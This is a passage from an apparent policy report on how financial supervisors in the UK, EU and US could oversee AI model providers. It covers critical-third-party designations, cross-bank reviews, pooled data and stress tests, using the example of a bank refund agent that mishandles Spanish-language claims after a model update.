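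| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Request information, inspect providers, make recommendations | 19 technology companies designated |
| US Bank Service Company Act | Examine a supplier's work for a bank as if the bank did it itself | Joint examinations of large technology suppliers |
| EU AI Act, enforced by the European Commission's AI Office | Request documents, evaluate general-purpose models, require a provider to restrict or withdraw one | Enforceable since August 2026 |

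The UK regime took a long time to produce its first designations. The Bank of England has monitored the risk since 2017 (HM Treasury, 2024), and Parliament created the powers in 2023. In April 2026 the Treasury Committee's chair complained that they were "sitting unused" (*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others in November (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

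The committee had asked for the major AI providers to be on the list by the end of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models as well as cloud services, but the regime covers only specific services that are critical to finance, and those may not include the models. Breeden has said the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability.

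Designation might not help the refund bank's customers, because the regime is about resilience. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, the supervisors' powers include requiring scenario tests and ordering skilled-person reviews. A provider could pass all of these even if its latest model misread Spanish, because the service would have stayed up. The rules also require designated providers to manage changes to their services carefully. Supervisors could try to apply that requirement to model updates, but its main purpose is to prevent disruption.

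DORA also focuses on keeping services running. The companies designated under it include Amazon Web Services, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

In 2019 Federal Reserve examiners used the US powers to inspect an Amazon cloud site in Virginia. US supervisors keep the results of such examinations confidential, so the public can't easily tell whether they have examined a model provider. The reach of the powers is also less clear when a provider sells its model to a bank's software supplier rather than to the bank.

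The AI Office's powers are the closest fit for the refund example, because they cover the model's behaviour. However, the office can evaluate a model only to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to check compliance with the AI Act when documents are not enough. It would be unlikely to prioritise wrongly rejected refunds. The office also doesn't have to announce its requests for documents, so a lack of announcements doesn't show that it has made none.

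### Looking across firms

Supervisors can learn a lot about shared faults from the examinations they already do. If they examine each of the 200 banks once a year, they start about four examinations a week. Even if only one examiner in ten ran test claims in Spanish, somebody would run them about every two and a half weeks. The first to find the fault could trigger a warning to the other 199 banks, which would otherwise wait an average of six months for their own examinations. This works only if examiners record which model version each agent uses and search each other's findings.

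A horizontal review, in which one team examines the same topic at several firms, does this more deliberately. After the Wells Fargo scandal, the OCC reviewed sales practices at more than 40 banks. For refund agents, a team could pick six banks on the old model version and six on the new one, and run the same 400 test claims at each. If all six banks on the new version had the problem with Spanish and the others didn't, the update would almost certainly be the cause. If only one bank had it, the examiners would look at that bank's own instructions and data. Twelve separate reviews at 157 hours each would take 1,884 hours. Writing the test claims once might save 30 hours at each of the other 11 banks, about a sixth of the total.

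Pooled data can reveal faults that are too small to detect at one bank. Suppose an update raised the rejection rate for Spanish-language claims from 30% to 33%. At one bank, rejections would rise from about 67 a week to 74, an increase within the normal weekly variation of about seven. Across 40 such banks, they would rise from about 2,690 to 2,960, an increase six times the normal variation in the combined total. The banks would have to define a rejection the same way and report the model version so that the supervisor could connect the increase to the update.

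Incident databases are much less precise when they rely on news reports. *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (OECD, 2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, covers the Bank's preparations for AI risks and notes that "No harm has occurred yet". A supervisor who counted entries would therefore include concerns about possible harm as well as actual failures. The data should improve from 2027, when UK firms will have to report more about their suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

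The Treasury Committee also recommended AI-specific stress tests. Breeden replied that the Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI could affect the economy and markets, adding AI to cyber and operational tests, and working with foreign counterparts to simulate herding among trading agents. None of these plans involves running the agents that banks use.

In a stress test of refund agents, supervisors could ask every bank what it would do if its model provider went offline for three days. Each bank's backup plan might look sound to its own examiner. But if 150 of the 200 banks planned to switch to the same second provider, or to hire temporary staff from the same few agencies, many of the plans would fail at the same time.

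These methods extend examination for shared faults. They rely on examiners to find out which models banks use, what the banks let their agents do, and whether the backup plans work. Pricing and trading are different because the harm shows up in the market. A supervisor would learn more from measuring prices across all the sellers than from visiting each one again, though examiners could then help find out why prices were high.

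### Objections to overseeing providers

Provider oversight can duplicate law in other jurisdictions. Britain and the EU have both designated businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Bloomberg, and a Bloomberg director responded to the UK designation by calling for "a coherent global approach". Participants in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) said that differences between UK, US and EU rules raised compliance costs and slowed their adoption of AI. UK and EU supervisors have agreed to coordinate and share information, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). That should help, but oversight also costs money, and UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover it, as Financial News reported in *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*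 (2026).

But having each bank question the provider separately involves even more duplication. If each of the OCC's 961 banks spent ten hours a year asking the same provider the same questions, they would use more than five years of one employee's time, and a small bank could do little to make the provider answer. A single examination with results all the banks could read would be cheaper and probably more thorough. However, banks might treat a clean report on the provider as a reason not to test their own agents.

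Relations between countries are harder to manage. Many of the most widely used models come from American companies, and the US government might object if a foreign supervisor demanded details of those companies' security weaknesses or unreleased models. Several of the companies the UK has designated are European subsidiaries, such as Microsoft Ireland, but the relevant engineers and records may be in the United States.

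The objection about expertise is the most serious, because a supervisor that struggles to hire people who can test a refund agent probably can't evaluate the model it runs on. The supervisor could borrow expertise from bodies that already evaluate models, and Breeden says the Bank of England works closely with the UK's AI Security Institute. It could also ask providers for something simpler, such as 30 days' notice of every update, with the old version still available. Each bank could then run its own test claims on both versions before switching, and the supervisor would not need to know how either model works.
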